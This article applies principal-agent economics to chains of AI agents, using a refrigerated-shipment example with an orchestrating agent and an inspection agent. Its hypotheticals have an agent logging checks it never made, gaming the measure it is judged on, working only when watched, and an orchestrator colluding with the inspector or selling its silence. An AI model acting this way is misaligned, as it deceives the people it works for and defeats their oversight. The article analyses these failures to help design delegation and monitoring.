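# Principal-agent problems and strategic non-compliance in chains of delegation to autonomous systems

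## Delegation and the principal-agent problem

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, that has its own aims and works partly out of the principal's sight. The agent may do less than the principal asked, or something different, and may hide this. Economists developed the theory from the 1970s onwards with employees, company managers and insurance policyholders in mind. Computer scientists have since applied it to AI agents, software systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf with little supervision.

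A company that ships refrigerated food might tell an orchestrating agent, an AI agent that divides work among other programs, to have every shipment checked before it leaves the warehouse. The orchestrator passes the job to an inspection agent, which should read the temperature, test the cooling unit and log the result. If a shipment arrives spoiled but its log entry reads "checked", the inspection agent may have done the check before the cooling unit failed on the road, or it may have written the entry without checking anything. The head office can't tell these two cases apart, so it is unclear who is responsible for the spoiled food.

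The orchestrator is the company's agent and the inspection agent's principal. A sequence like this, in which each agent is the principal of the next one down, is a chain of delegation.

"Answering for" the food can mean three things. A party is causally responsible if the food would have arrived sound, or would have been more likely to, had that party acted differently. A party is morally responsible if it deserves blame, which usually requires that it also had some control over what it did and knew, or was in a position to know, what might follow. A party is legally responsible if the law obliges it to pay compensation or accept a penalty. Courts often look for fault first, but in some cases the law makes a principal pay for its agent's wrong even when the principal was not at fault. Different parties can bear these responsibilities. If the inspection agent skipped the check, it is a cause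 of the loss, but it is doubtful whether software can deserve blame, and the customer will seek compensation from the company either way.

All of these judgements depend partly on what the inspection agent did and partly on what the company should have expected it to do, given the terms of the delegation. The economic theory is mainly relevant to what the company should have expected.

### Where the theory came from

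Economists first studied organisations whose members all want the same thing. In the theory of teams, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in a 1972 book, members hold different information, and the only difficulty is coordinating them. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, place the start of incentive theory where conflicting objectives and private information occur together. An inspector who shared the company's aims would check without prompting. If the inspector had other aims but no private information, the company could write the check into a contract and enforce it.

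In May 1973 the economist Stephen Ross, in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, formulated the problem in a way that later work kept. The agent chooses an act, the act and chance together produce a payoff, and a fee schedule settled beforehand determines the agent's share. The fee depends on the payoff but not on the act. A principal that could see the act might order the right one, but watching agents that closely would cost more than it brings in. Barry Mitnick presented an institutional version of the theory at a political science meeting the same year, and says in *Papers on the Theory of Agency* that he worked independently of Ross. Mitnick's premise was that principals never get quite the behaviour they want, because perfecting it is not worthwhile.

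Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, applied the idea to managers who run companies with other people's money. They defined agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on "bonding" (guaranteeing its good conduct, or compensation if it misbehaves), and the residual loss from decisions that still diverge from the principal's interest. They thought the problem existed at every level of a firm and in any cooperative effort, including the co-authoring of their own paper.

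Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked what a principal should do with imperfect evidence about an agent's conduct. He had faced this problem in his first job, which he describes in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016). His task was to collect data from the factories of a Finnish conglomerate for a model that would guide its investments. The factory staff wanted to know which numbers to enter so that their own plant would get its money.

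### One principal and one inspector

The basic model has two parties, so here the company deals directly with the inspector, without the orchestrator. A middle tier adds its own losses, and standard theory has some trouble explaining why one exists at all. Mookherjee (2009) observes in *Incentives in Hierarchies* that a principal in the standard model could just as well collect every agent's information and issue every instruction itself.

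A sound delivery is worth 1000 to the company and a spoiled one is worth nothing. The food arrives sound with probability 0.9 if the inspector makes the check and 0.6 if it doesn't. Checking costs the inspector 30, in time, effort or a computing budget that it could spend on something else. Whether an AI agent has costs in this sense is a separate question, but the arithmetic applies to any agent that behaves as if it did. The company sees the state of the food on arrival but not whether the inspector checked. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard. For now, both parties care only about their average gain, not about risk.

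Suppose first that the company could see the check and pay for it directly. It would pay 30, the food would arrive sound nine times in ten, and the company would net an average of 900 − 30 = 870 per shipment. A court would also have to be able to observe the check, because otherwise neither party could enforce a contract about it. Laffont and Martimort treat separately the case where both parties know what happened but no court can observe it.

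Now suppose the company can't see whether the inspector makes the check. With no bonus, the inspector skips it and the company nets 600. With a flat fee of 30, the inspector still skips it and the company nets only 570. Pay has to depend on something the company can see, which here is the state of the food. Let *g* be the inspector's pay when the food arrives sound and *s* its pay when the food arrives spoiled. If the company wants the check made, its choice of *g* and *s* must meet three conditions.

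The participation constraint requires that the inspector prefer the job to its next-best option, whose value is zero here:

0.9*g* + 0.1*s* − 30 ≥ 0

The incentive constraint requires that checking bring the inspector at least as much as skipping:

0.9*g* + 0.1*s* − 30 ≥ 0.6*g* + 0.4*s*

This reduces to *g* − *s* ≥ 30/(0.9 − 0.6) = 100. The gap between the two payments has to be at least 100.

Finally, pay cannot fall below zero, so *g* and *s* are each zero or more. Economists call this limited liability. The same three conditions appear throughout the current literature, including the survey *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) and more specialised work such as *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026).

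The cheapest solution sets *s* at zero and *g* at 100. Any payment for spoiled food would be wasted, because an inspector that skips is more likely to collect it. Dütting and colleagues state the general rule that a principal should pay an agent with two possible actions only for the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio, which is the outcome that the desired action makes more probable by the largest factor. The ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for sound food and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for spoiled food.

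With a bonus of 100, the inspector checks, and the company nets 0.9 × (1000 − 100) = 810. This is 210 more than it would net without a bonus, but 60 less than the 870 it would net if it could see the check. The shortfall of 60 is the agency loss, the difference between what a principal would get from a faithful, fully observed agent and what it actually gets. Without the bonus, the agency loss would be 270. The agency loss excludes the one shipment in ten that spoils after a proper check, since a faithful inspector would lose that shipment too.

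The less difference the check makes, the larger the bonus must be. Suppose that unchecked food arrived sound with probability 0.85 instead of 0.6. The check would still be worth making, because it would add 50 to the expected value of the delivery at a cost of 30. But the bonus would have to be 30/0.05 = 600, which would leave the company with 360, compared with 850 if it paid no bonus. With the other numbers unchanged, the company stops paying for the check once it raises the probability of sound food by less than about 16 percentage points, although the check is worth its cost whenever it adds more than 3 points. Paying for results is therefore a poor way to secure precautions against rare faults, including many safety checks.

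*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* defines the incentive constraint by the agent's beliefs about the world, which may differ from the principal's. An inspector that thinks a check raises the odds only from 0.6 to 0.8 will skip the check if the bonus is 100, and would need a bonus of 150 to do it.

Under this contract, the company knows that the inspector checked, because the bonus makes checking worthwhile. A spoiled shipment is therefore bad luck, but the inspector still loses its 100. Holmström points out in his lecture how odd this is, since the contract looks as though the principal were using the outcome to detect shirking, when in the model there is none to detect. In 1979 he wrote that agents in this position carry "excess responsibility for the outcome". So a principal can have good reason to make an agent pay for an outcome for which nobody would blame it, and a withheld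 bonus is weak evidence of who was at fault.

### The inspector's surplus

The inspector earns 90 on average, of which 30 covers the cost of checking and 60 is a rent, meaning pay beyond what the inspector needs in order to accept the job. The rent exists because an inspector who skipped the check would still collect the bonus six times in ten, which is worth 60 on average, so checking has to bring at least that much after its cost. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016), in *Moral Hazard*, list this trade-off between incentives and rents among the main ones in the model.

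A fine or a deposit removes the inspector's surplus. With a deposit, the inspector hands over 60 before the job. The company returns the 60 and adds 40 if the food arrives sound, and keeps the deposit if it arrives spoiled. The difference between the two results is still 100, so the inspector still checks, but the inspector's average gain is now 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 60 − 30 = 0. The company pays out 30 on average and nets the full 870. A fine of 60 for spoiled food, with a payment of 40 for sound food, has the same effect.

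| Arrangement | Inspector gets if sound | Inspector gets if spoiled | Check made? | Inspector's average gain | Company's average net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company sees the check and pays for it | 30 | 30 | yes | 0 | 870 |
| No bonus | 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 600 |
| Bonus of 100 | 100 | 0 | yes | 60 | 810 |
| Deposit of 60, plus 40 for sound food | 40 | −60 | yes | 0 | 870 |

In Jensen and Meckling's terms, the deposit is a form of bonding. Holmström describes a more drastic version in which the principal rents the whole business to the agent. The inspector would pay the company 870 and keep whatever the delivery was worth. It would then check in its own interest, and it would lose the entire 870 whenever the food spoiled.

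Hidden action would hardly matter if agents could always bear such losses. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that a principal gains nothing from monitoring a risk-neutral agent, but their result depends on the agent being able to bear losses as well as gains. Many agents have no money to lose. An inspection program with no assets cannot post 60, although the firm that operates it perhaps could.

Others can afford the deposit but dislike the gamble, and Holmström's 1979 model is about them. A risk-averse inspector wants compensation for the chance of losing its deposit through bad luck, so the principal has to trade incentives against insurance. In a later version with linear pay, which he reviews in the lecture, the best share of output to give the agent is 1/(1 + *r*σ²*c*″), where *r* measures the agent's aversion to risk, σ² the noise in the measure of performance, and *c*″ how steeply the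 cost of extra effort rises. If either the noise or the risk aversion is zero, the agent gets the whole output. As either grows, the share shrinks and the agent works less hard.

### Better evidence about the check

The bonus of 100 is expensive because the state of the food is a crude signal of whether the inspector did its job. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, an additional signal has value to the principal if and only if it carries information about what the agent did beyond what is already in the outcome. Even a very noisy signal can meet this condition. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists consider this the most robust result in the moral hazard literature.

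Suppose the company fits a sensor to the container door. The sensor records an opening 80 per cent of the time when the inspector checks and, through false alarms, 20 per cent of the time when it does not, regardless of the food's condition. The company now pays the bonus only if the food arrives sound and the sensor has recorded an opening. An inspector that checks meets both conditions with probability 0.72, and one that skips with probability 0.12. The necessary bonus therefore falls to 30/0.6 = 50, the average payment to 36 and the inspector's surplus to 6. The company nets 864, so it recovers 54 of the 60 it was losing, even with a rather poor sensor.

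An inspector that can write "checked" in the log without effort or penalty will write it whether it checked or not, so the entry carries no information about whether the check happened. Rewarding the inspector for the entry gives it a reason to write the entry but no reason to check. A log can still be useful if it includes something the inspector cannot produce without checking, such as a temperature curve that requires opening the container.

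Some signals do not belong in the contract even though they are accurate and relevant to the loss. Holmström's example is insurance against break-ins. If precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not the amount stolen, the insurer should charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest of any loss, because the amount reveals nothing further about the precautions. Likewise, it should make no difference to the inspector whether half the load spoiled or all of it, provided that the check affects only whether spoilage occurs. Other signals are useful because they clear the agent of blame. Holmström writes that farm workers should not be held responsible when a natural disaster destroys a crop, apart from any share of the risk they had agreed to carry. A record that the truck stood broken down in the sun for two days clears the inspector in the same way.

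The principle may not hold when, as with the inspector, the agent is indifferent to risk and pay cannot go below zero. Suppose the company could read the door sensor only after a spoiled delivery. The probability of spoiled food and a recorded opening is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 if the inspector checked and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 if it did not. Paying for that combination would therefore not improve incentives, and the best contract is still 100 for sound food. The signal is informative, since a spoiled delivery without a recorded opening strongly suggests a skipped check. But Holmström's proof relies on raising pay slightly in one case and lowering it slightly in the other, and the company cannot lower the inspector's pay after a spoiled delivery because it is already zero.

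The company could instead use a conclusive investigation, which Holmström mentions running only after bad outcomes to save on costs. Suppose the company pays 75 per shipment unless the food spoils and an investigation shows that the inspector skipped the check. An inspector that checks receives 75 every time and keeps 45 after its costs. One that skips receives 75 six times in ten, so it also averages 45. The incentive constraint holds, and no inspector loses money through bad luck. The company investigates one shipment in ten and does better than with the simple bonus as long as an investigation costs less than 150. But if the scheme works, the investigations never find a skipped check, and the company will be tempted to stop paying for them. Once the inspector expects that, it has no reason to check.

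Holmström notes that random audits can work even when the chance of an audit is arbitrarily small, provided the penalties are very high. But if the worst penalty is losing one's pay, auditing one shipment in ten works only if that pay is 300.

Under the model's assumptions, the company could improve on the investigation scheme by paying the inspector 300 when the food spoils and the investigation confirms a check, and nothing otherwise. The inspector's surplus would disappear, because an inspector that skipped the check could never collect. But the inspector would also have an incentive to check the shipment and then switch off the cooling, and the ability to sabotage the cargo is one of the things the model leaves out. Dütting and colleagues warn that optimal contracts can pay less for better outcomes and can be sensitive to small errors in the assumed numbers.

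### Several tasks, only some of them measured

Real jobs involve more than one task. The inspector has to read the temperature, which leaves a data trail, and check the seals and packaging, which does not. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that strong incentives for the measured task can do harm. They began with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression and focus on the basic skills that are tested.

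Their formal example is a home-remodelling contract. The client cares about punctual completion, which is easy to measure, and about qualities such as courtesy and attention to detail, which are not. The contractor must divide its attention between them, and the job is worthless if it ignores the unmeasured qualities entirely. If the client pays a bonus for punctuality, the contractor puts all its attention into punctuality. If the client pays a flat wage, the contractor has no reason to prefer one split to another and is willing to follow the client's wishes. The best linear contract therefore includes no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

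The result depends on Holmström and Milgrom's assumption that people take some pleasure in work up to a point, so that a flat wage still buys a fair amount of effort. The inspector in the shipment example, however, does nothing on a flat wage, because its check costs 30 from the start. For an agent like that, low-powered pay removes the effort along with the distortion, and the company has to find a way to measure the neglected task or do without it.

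The problem is more serious when the agent can raise the measured figure without doing the work. In a simple model from Holmström's lecture, the measure is the sum of real work and manipulation, and the principal values only the work. The more strongly the principal rewards the measure, the more it pays for manipulation. His main case is the American bank Wells Fargo. The bank tightened its sales targets for branch managers and measured their performance daily, and some of them opened accounts in customers' names without the customers' knowledge. The accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million. The penalties came to $185 million, thousands of employees lost their jobs, and the damage to the bank's reputation cost it more than the fines. In Atlanta, where schools were under pressure over test results, investigators found cheating in 44 of 56 schools. An inspection agent that logs checks it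 never made would, like those managers, be manipulating a measure because it is judged on that measure.

Paying the agent a share of the real result gives the principal some protection against options it has not thought of. Dütting and colleagues report a theorem by the economist Gabriel Carroll: when the agent may have more actions available than the principal knows about, the contract with the best worst-case guarantee pays the agent a fixed fraction of the value produced. The bonus of 100 on a delivery worth 1000 fits this form, with a fraction of one tenth. The inspector can secure an average gain of 60 from the options the company knows about, so it will choose an unknown option only if that brings at least 60. Since its pay is a tenth of the delivery's value, the delivery must then be worth at least 600 on average. The company keeps nine tenths of that value, or at least 540, whereas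 a bonus per log entry gives it no such guarantee.

Holmström and Milgrom also considered how to divide tasks among agents. In their model, each task should be the responsibility of just one agent, with the easily measured tasks going to one agent and the rest to another. The principal can then give the first agent strong incentives without leading it to neglect tasks that are hard to measure. They relied on several simplifying assumptions and called the results suggestive. Under this approach, the food company would assign the temperature readings and the seals to separate inspectors, which would also make it easier to tell who failed.

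### Hidden information

The example so far assumes that the company knows what kind of inspector it is hiring. Under hidden information, or adverse selection, the agent starts the job knowing something relevant that the principal does not, such as its own ability or aims.

Suppose there is also a second inspector whose checks are worthless, so the food arrives sound with probability 0.6 whether or not it checks. The company cannot tell the two inspectors apart. If it offers the second one the bonus of 100, that inspector accepts, does nothing and earns 60 on average. The company nets 0.6 × 900 = 540, less than it would have with no inspector. The company can deter the incapable inspector by requiring a deposit of 78, which it returns with an extra 42 if the food arrives sound. The capable inspector breaks even, because its expected gain of 0.9 × 42 − 0.1 × 78 = 30 equals its cost of checking.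 The incapable one would lose 6 per shipment on average, so it stays away.

This is screening, in which the principal designs terms that lead agents to sort themselves. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, discuss it alongside signalling, in which the better agent volunteers costly evidence of its quality, as the seller of a sound used car does by offering a warranty. The deposit also discourages a capable inspector from skipping, so one contract can address both problems. According to Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025), in *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, the best contract for a seller with hidden costs, hidden effort and limited liability always combines features that economists otherwise find in separate models.

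Self-selection works only if agents know which type they are. An inspector that wrongly believes its checks are effective will pay the deposit in good faith, and the company will discover the mistake when it finds spoiled food.

### What monitoring, bonuses and screening repair

Monitoring addresses hidden action directly, but only for the part of the job it covers. It lets the company pay the inspector for doing the check rather than for the result, and it can show that a bad result came from bad luck rather than poor work. But monitoring costs money, and it doesn't improve unwatched tasks. It can make them worse, because the inspector shifts its attention to what the company can see. Its reliability also depends on the monitor, so if the company relies on the orchestrator to watch the inspector, the orchestrator's report needs the same scrutiny as the inspector's.

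A principal can pay bonuses for results without monitoring the agent. Bonuses work well when the result is easy to measure and depends strongly on the agent's conduct. But they leave the agent with a surplus unless it can post a deposit, they become too expensive when used to encourage precautions that seldom matter, and they make manipulation profitable wherever the agent can influence the measure. They also can't make an incapable agent capable, and the incapable inspector still collects the bonus six times in ten.

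Screening happens before the job starts, so a test of ability would keep out incapable inspectors but would not affect how a capable one behaves afterwards. A capable inspector can still save 30 on every shipment by writing "checked" without doing the check, and the model predicts that it will unless its pay or some later evidence depends on the check.

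## How control is lost along a chain of delegation

The inspector can write "checked" without checking, however short or long the chain is. Adding the orchestrator creates a further problem because both the head office's order to the warehouse and the inspector's report back must pass through it. Economists use the term "control loss" for the share of a superior's intentions that subordinates fail to carry out, accumulated over the levels of a chain.

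### Loss without bad faith

Williamson (1967) proposed a simple model in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*. Each subordinate carries out a fraction *a* of what the superior intends, where *a* lies between 0 and 1. A chain of *n* levels contains *n* − 1 handovers, so if the fraction is the same at each one, the bottom level carries out *a*ⁿ⁻¹ of what the top intended. With five levels, this is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, when *a* = 0.95, and about 0.66 when *a* = 0.90. The shipment chain has three levels, so the same values of *a* give about 0.90 and 0.81.

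Control can be lost in this way without anyone disobeying. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass descriptions and arguments along a line by word of mouth. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings, and opinions turned into their opposites, while the participants believed they had left out only inessential details. In a series of eighteen drawings, each copied from the one before, an owl became a recognisable cat.

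Williamson expected similar garbling in firms, both in the instructions passed down and in the information passed up. He thought it would occur even if subordinates fully shared their superiors' objectives, and would be worse if they did not. In the shipment chain, "check every refrigerated shipment" might reach the inspector as "check the refrigerated shipments on today's list". The inspector could then follow its instructions exactly, report truthfully, and still leave much of the cargo unchecked.

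Multiplying the fractions assumes that nobody lower down restores what an earlier handover lost. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) defend this assumption in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. If 90 per cent of an order survives the first handover and 95 per cent of that survives the second, 85.5 per cent arrives, and it would be odd to expect later levels to correct the garbled tenth. They reject a rival model by Marris and Mueller (1980), in which good monitoring keeps errors from building up, arguing that a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. Their argument is convincing when each level knows the order only from the level above, but less so when an inspector knows enough about frozen fish to spot a wrong temperature in its instructions, or when the head office sends everyone the original text.

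A firm can shorten the chain by giving each manager more people to oversee, but then each subordinate gets less attention. A hundred workers need three levels if each manager has ten subordinates, and four levels if each has five. If *a* is 0.95 in the flatter firm, the taller one does better only if closer supervision raises *a* above about 0.966. In Williamson's model, this loss of control limits the size of firms, because each new level multiplies the workforce by the number of subordinates per manager, *s*, but multiplies output only by *a* times *s*, and also adds managers' wages. The limit disappears as *a* approaches 1.

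Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also let the quality of communication change over time. In their simulations, the head of every organisation eventually lacked the information to diagnose what was wrong, even in a stable environment. They call this a conjecture that the simulations make plausible, and the result depends on how they assume communication decays.

### Supervision and what it transmits

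Williamson took *a* as given. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, tried to derive it from incentives, and came to doubt that loss of control limits the size of firms. In their model, as Mookherjee describes it, everyone dislikes work and supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates. If a supervisor learns what fraction of the week a subordinate worked, which happens with some probability, the firm pays only for that fraction. Otherwise it pays the full wage. A supervisor with more subordinates is less likely to learn how much any one of them worked, so each works less.

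But this loss need not grow with the number of levels. The firm can give supervisors and workers the same wage, the same number of people per superior and the same chance of being checked. Everyone below the owner then works as hard as a worker whom the owner watches in person, however many levels the firm has. If the owner earns more by supervising workers than by doing the production work alone, profits grow without limit as the owner adds levels.

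The result depends on workers not knowing when someone is watching. Calvo and Wellisz also considered workers who know when they are being watched and work only then. To keep *n* of them busy for 90 per cent of the week, the firm needs *n* supervisors who each watch for 90 per cent of the week, and those supervisors need just as much watching themselves. The owner, at the top, would have to do 0.9*n* weeks of watching every week, which is impossible even with two workers. Random checks remove the problem, because one supervisor can then keep several people at work. An inspection agent that could predict which containers the head office will reopen would have reason to check only those.

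Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think the claim of unlimited size holds only with "brave additional assumptions", and they credit Camacho and White's *Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1981) with refuting it mathematically. Mookherjee later presents the result as sound and reports that it also holds in models by Datta and Tsumagari in which nobody can monitor supervisors' effort directly. In 1994, Yingyi Qian restored a limit by making revenue depend on the effort of every level multiplied together. Mookherjee objects that this leaves the loss unexplained, since it is unclear why a supervisor's effort should matter beyond its effect on the people supervised. Economists still lack an agreed account of where Williamson's *a* comes from. Calvo and Wellisz also assume that supervisors report honestly whatever they find, which is more troubling for the shipment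 chain.

Ouchi (1978), in *The transmission of control through organizational hierarchy*, used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare how well two kinds of control pass down a hierarchy. The two kinds were behaviour control, in which managers set rules and procedures and watch whether people follow them, and output control, in which managers judge people by what they produce. Output control passed through three levels with relatively little loss, whereas behaviour control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. Ouchi's explanation was that local conditions determine how closely a manager supervises conduct, so there is no reason to expect managers at the level below to supervise as closely.

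Although the questionnaires show how similar control is at different levels rather than whether people obey, the finding suggests that an instruction about results, such as "deliver the food sound", will pass down a chain more reliably than one about behaviour, such as "open each container and read the temperature". This is a problem for the company because it wants the containers checked, and paying for results is an expensive way to get people to check them.

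### The shipment chain with three tiers

Suppose that relaying the order costs the orchestrator 10, and that the inspector checks the food only if it receives the order. The other numbers stay the same, so the check still costs 30 and raises the chance of sound food from 0.6 to 0.9. The orchestrator's pay, like the inspector's, cannot fall below zero. If the company could see everything, it would pay 40 for the two tasks and net 900 − 40 = 860.

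Suppose first that the company pays both agents directly. The inspector, once it has the order, needs the same bonus of 100 as before. The orchestrator expects the inspector to check if the order arrives, so relaying it also raises the chance of sound food by 0.3. Its bonus *b* must satisfy

0.9*b* − 10 ≥ 0.6*b*

which gives *b* ≥ 10/0.3 = 33.3. The company pays 133.3 in bonuses when the food arrives sound, and nets 0.9 × (1000 − 133.3) = 780. The orchestrator earns a surplus of 20 and the inspector a surplus of 60.

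Now suppose that the company pays only the orchestrator, which hires the inspector out of its own bonus *B* and cannot see the check either. To get a check, the orchestrator has to promise the inspector 100 for sound food. If it relays the order, it keeps *B* − 100 nine times in ten and bears the relaying cost of 10. If it keeps the order to itself, it hires nobody and keeps the whole of *B* six times in ten. It relays the order only if

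0.9(*B* − 100) − 10 ≥ 0.6*B*

which gives 0.3*B* ≥ 100, or *B* ≥ 333.3. The company then nets 0.9 × (1000 − 333.3) = 600. That is exactly what it would net if it paid no bonus and nobody checked anything.

The bonus is so large because the orchestrator counts the inspector's surplus as a cost. The check itself costs 30, but the orchestrator pays 90 on average to get it done, and relaying adds another 10, for a total of 100. If the orchestrator didn't have to pay the inspector's bonus, its cost would be only 10. The company must also leave the orchestrator a surplus of 200 per shipment. Mookherjee describes a closely related effect when agents have private information about their costs, and calls it the double marginalisation of rents, because a manufacturer and a retailer similarly each add a margin to the price of the same product.

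Adding another tier would make the check too expensive. A second orchestrator above the first, also with a relaying cost of 10, would need a bonus of (10 + 0.9 × 333.3)/0.3 = 1033, which is more than the delivery is worth. Each tier that can't observe the one below roughly triples the bonus. How valuable the delivery must be to justify the check also depends on who pays whom. The two tasks are worth their cost when a sound delivery is worth more than about 133, but a company that pays both agents directly will want the check only when the delivery is worth more than 400, and a company that pays only the orchestrator will want it only above 1000.

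### When delegated contracting costs nothing

Economists have also proved that a principal can sometimes let an agent hire and pay subordinates without losing anything. In the version that Mookherjee surveys, two agents each produce something, and each privately knows its own unit cost. The principal contracts with the first agent, who contracts with the second. The principal earns as much as it would by contracting with both directly if three conditions hold. The first agent must accept its contract before it communicates with the second. The principal must observe the total revenue and either what the first agent pays the second or how much the first agent itself contributes. The first agent must be indifferent to risk and able to bear losses.

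This theorem is about hidden costs, and the shipment chain has hidden action instead, but the ability to bear losses matters just as much there. Suppose the orchestrator pays the company 200 in advance. It still receives 333.3 for sound food and passes 100 of that to the inspector. Before the cost of relaying, it gains 33.3 when the food is sound and loses 200 when it is spoiled. On average it breaks even, and the company nets 800. The company could also net 800 by paying both agents directly and charging the orchestrator only 20 in advance. Delegation therefore requires an orchestrator that can afford to lose ten times as much.

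It also helps if the orchestrator can see what the inspector does. The orchestrator can then pay the inspector 30 for the check itself, which brings the orchestrator's total cost to 40. A bonus of 40/0.3 = 133.3 is then enough, and the company nets 780, the same as when it pays both agents directly without any advance payment.

| Arrangement | Orchestrator's average gain | Inspector's average gain | Company's average net |
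|---|---|---|---|
| No bonuses and no check | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Company pays both agents | 20 | 60 | 780 |
| Company pays the orchestrator, which cannot see the check | 200 | 60 | 600 |
| Company pays the orchestrator, which can see the check | 80 | 0 | 780 |
| Company pays the orchestrator, which cannot see the check but pays 200 in advance | 0 | 60 | 800 |

In Mookherjee's setting, an agent that already knows its subordinate's costs when it signs its contract can profit from that knowledge as well as from knowing its own costs. If it signs before it learns its subordinate's costs, the principal can recover the expected profit in advance. The agent will then lose money when costs turn out high, so the first condition is of little use without the third. In *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, McAfee and McMillan (1990) modelled firms in which agents profit from private information of this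 kind, and found that the inefficiency depends on the length of the hierarchy.

A manager who keeps part of the value that subordinates add, but bears the full cost of paying them, will buy too little from them. A principal who can observe those payments can correct this by paying the manager a salary plus a share of divisional profit, meaning revenue minus what the manager pays subordinates. Because the share is less than one, the manager bears only part of each payment, which makes using subordinates cheaper. If the manager's own unit cost is equally likely to be anything from zero up to some maximum, the share is one half under the formula in Mookherjee's survey.

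The same share makes kickbacks profitable. If the manager reports an extra payment of 10 to the subordinate, the manager's own pay falls by only 5. The subordinate can privately hand back 8, and both gain at the principal's expense. So the result holds only if the principal sees the true payments. Mookherjee thinks the result fits, if anything, defence procurement or health care contracts, where the agents are large corporations with ample funds. Managers inside a firm tend to dislike risk and have limited means. An orchestrating program with no assets is more like them than like a defence contractor.

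Delegation can even benefit the principal when a manager knows the subordinates' costs and the principal doesn't. In one family of models that Mookherjee describes, the principal does better by delegating to such a manager if the subordinates' products complement each other. This is because one subordinate's low cost raises demand for the other's work, and the manager takes this into account. If the products are close substitutes, the principal does better by dealing with the subordinates directly. For example, putting a manager in charge of two rival inspectors would end the competition that keeps their prices down.

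### A supervisor that can sell its silence

Suppose the company uses the orchestrator to watch the inspector. It pays the inspector 30 per shipment unless the orchestrator produces proof of a skipped check, which the orchestrator can always obtain. If the orchestrator is honest, the inspector gains nothing by skipping. But an orchestrator on a flat fee earns the same amount if it keeps quiet. The inspector saves 30 by skipping the check and can offer the orchestrator part of that for its silence.

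Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) made this possibility central to the theory of hierarchies. He argued that a three-tier chain is more than two ordinary principal-agent problems in a row, because the lower two tiers can collude against the top. His remedy is to make the supervisor's reward for reporting at least as large as the largest bribe the agent could afford. Here, the company would promise the orchestrator slightly more than 30 for each proven skip. No bribe would then be worthwhile, so the inspector would check, and the company would never have to pay the reward.

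That reward is safe only if the orchestrator cannot cause the failure it reports. An orchestrator that does not relay the order saves the cost of 10, and can then prove that nobody checked the container and claim the reward of more than 30. The company would therefore have to require proof that the inspector received the order.

In the published model, as Mookherjee describes it, the supervisor reports on the agent's productivity rather than on misconduct, and the principal does have to pay the reward. The agent knows whether its productivity is high or low. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof, which it can hide but not forge. An agent with high productivity wants the principal to think its productivity is low, because the principal would then expect less work for the same pay.

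Suppose the warehouse company can see whether a check took place but not what it cost the inspector. In half the containers, a built-in probe reduces the cost of checking from 30 to 10, and the orchestrator can prove which containers have one. Without any reports, the company pays 30 every time. With honest reports, it would pay 10 for the easy containers and save an average of 10 per shipment. But the inspector would give the orchestrator up to 20 to keep each easy container secret, so the company must offer a reward of at least 20 for reporting one, which uses up the saving. The company can recover the money only by cutting the orchestrator's fixed fee by an average of 10 per shipment. An orchestrator that cares only about its average pay would accept the cut. One that dislikes risk would want compensation because its income would now depend on how many easy containers arrive. If the orchestrator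 has no fixed fee, the company can't recover the money.

With a risk-averse supervisor, the principal therefore does best to combine the reward with weaker incentives for the agent, so that the agent has less to gain from bribing the supervisor. The agent then works less hard than it would under an incorruptible supervisor. Mookherjee adds that even a supervisor too risk-averse to accept any such reward can be worth hiring if it costs little. It will still present proof that the agent faced difficult conditions, because both of them want the principal to know that.

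In the 1985 version, Tirole used a production engineer who samples a worker's output for faulty pieces, while the principal sees only that the pieces have arrived. If the principal can observe all payments between the engineer and the worker, a fixed salary is enough to keep the engineer honest. If the two can make a private agreement after the engineer has signed with the principal, they will choose whichever report brings in the most money and share the proceeds. The principal then learns nothing, however much it pays, and has no reason to hire an engineer. An engineer may still be worth hiring if the principal later sees some evidence of quality, because the engineer's pay can depend on it. In the shipment example, the state of the food gives the company such evidence.

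Tirole thought most bribes inside organisations would take forms other than money. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly as evidence of coalitions. Foremen there usually sided with their employees and were a poor source of information about their workshops. Tirole concluded from the theory that long working relationships can harm the principal because they help people honour secret bargains. This might explain why organisations bring in outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. He also thought the danger of coalitions explains why organisations give middle managers less discretion than their knowledge would justify and rely on impersonal rules instead.

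Contracting directly with both lower tiers may lose its advantage over contracting with the supervisor alone if the two tiers can collude. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) compares these arrangements for a risk-averse supervisor who has an imperfect signal of the agent's cost and no hard proof. The principal does equally well under both. The paper also finds that the principal benefits most when the supervisor knows something about the agent's cost but not everything. A supervisor who knows nothing is no help, and neither is one who knows the cost exactly, because nothing then hinders the supervisor and agent from agreeing on a false report and behaving as a single agent.

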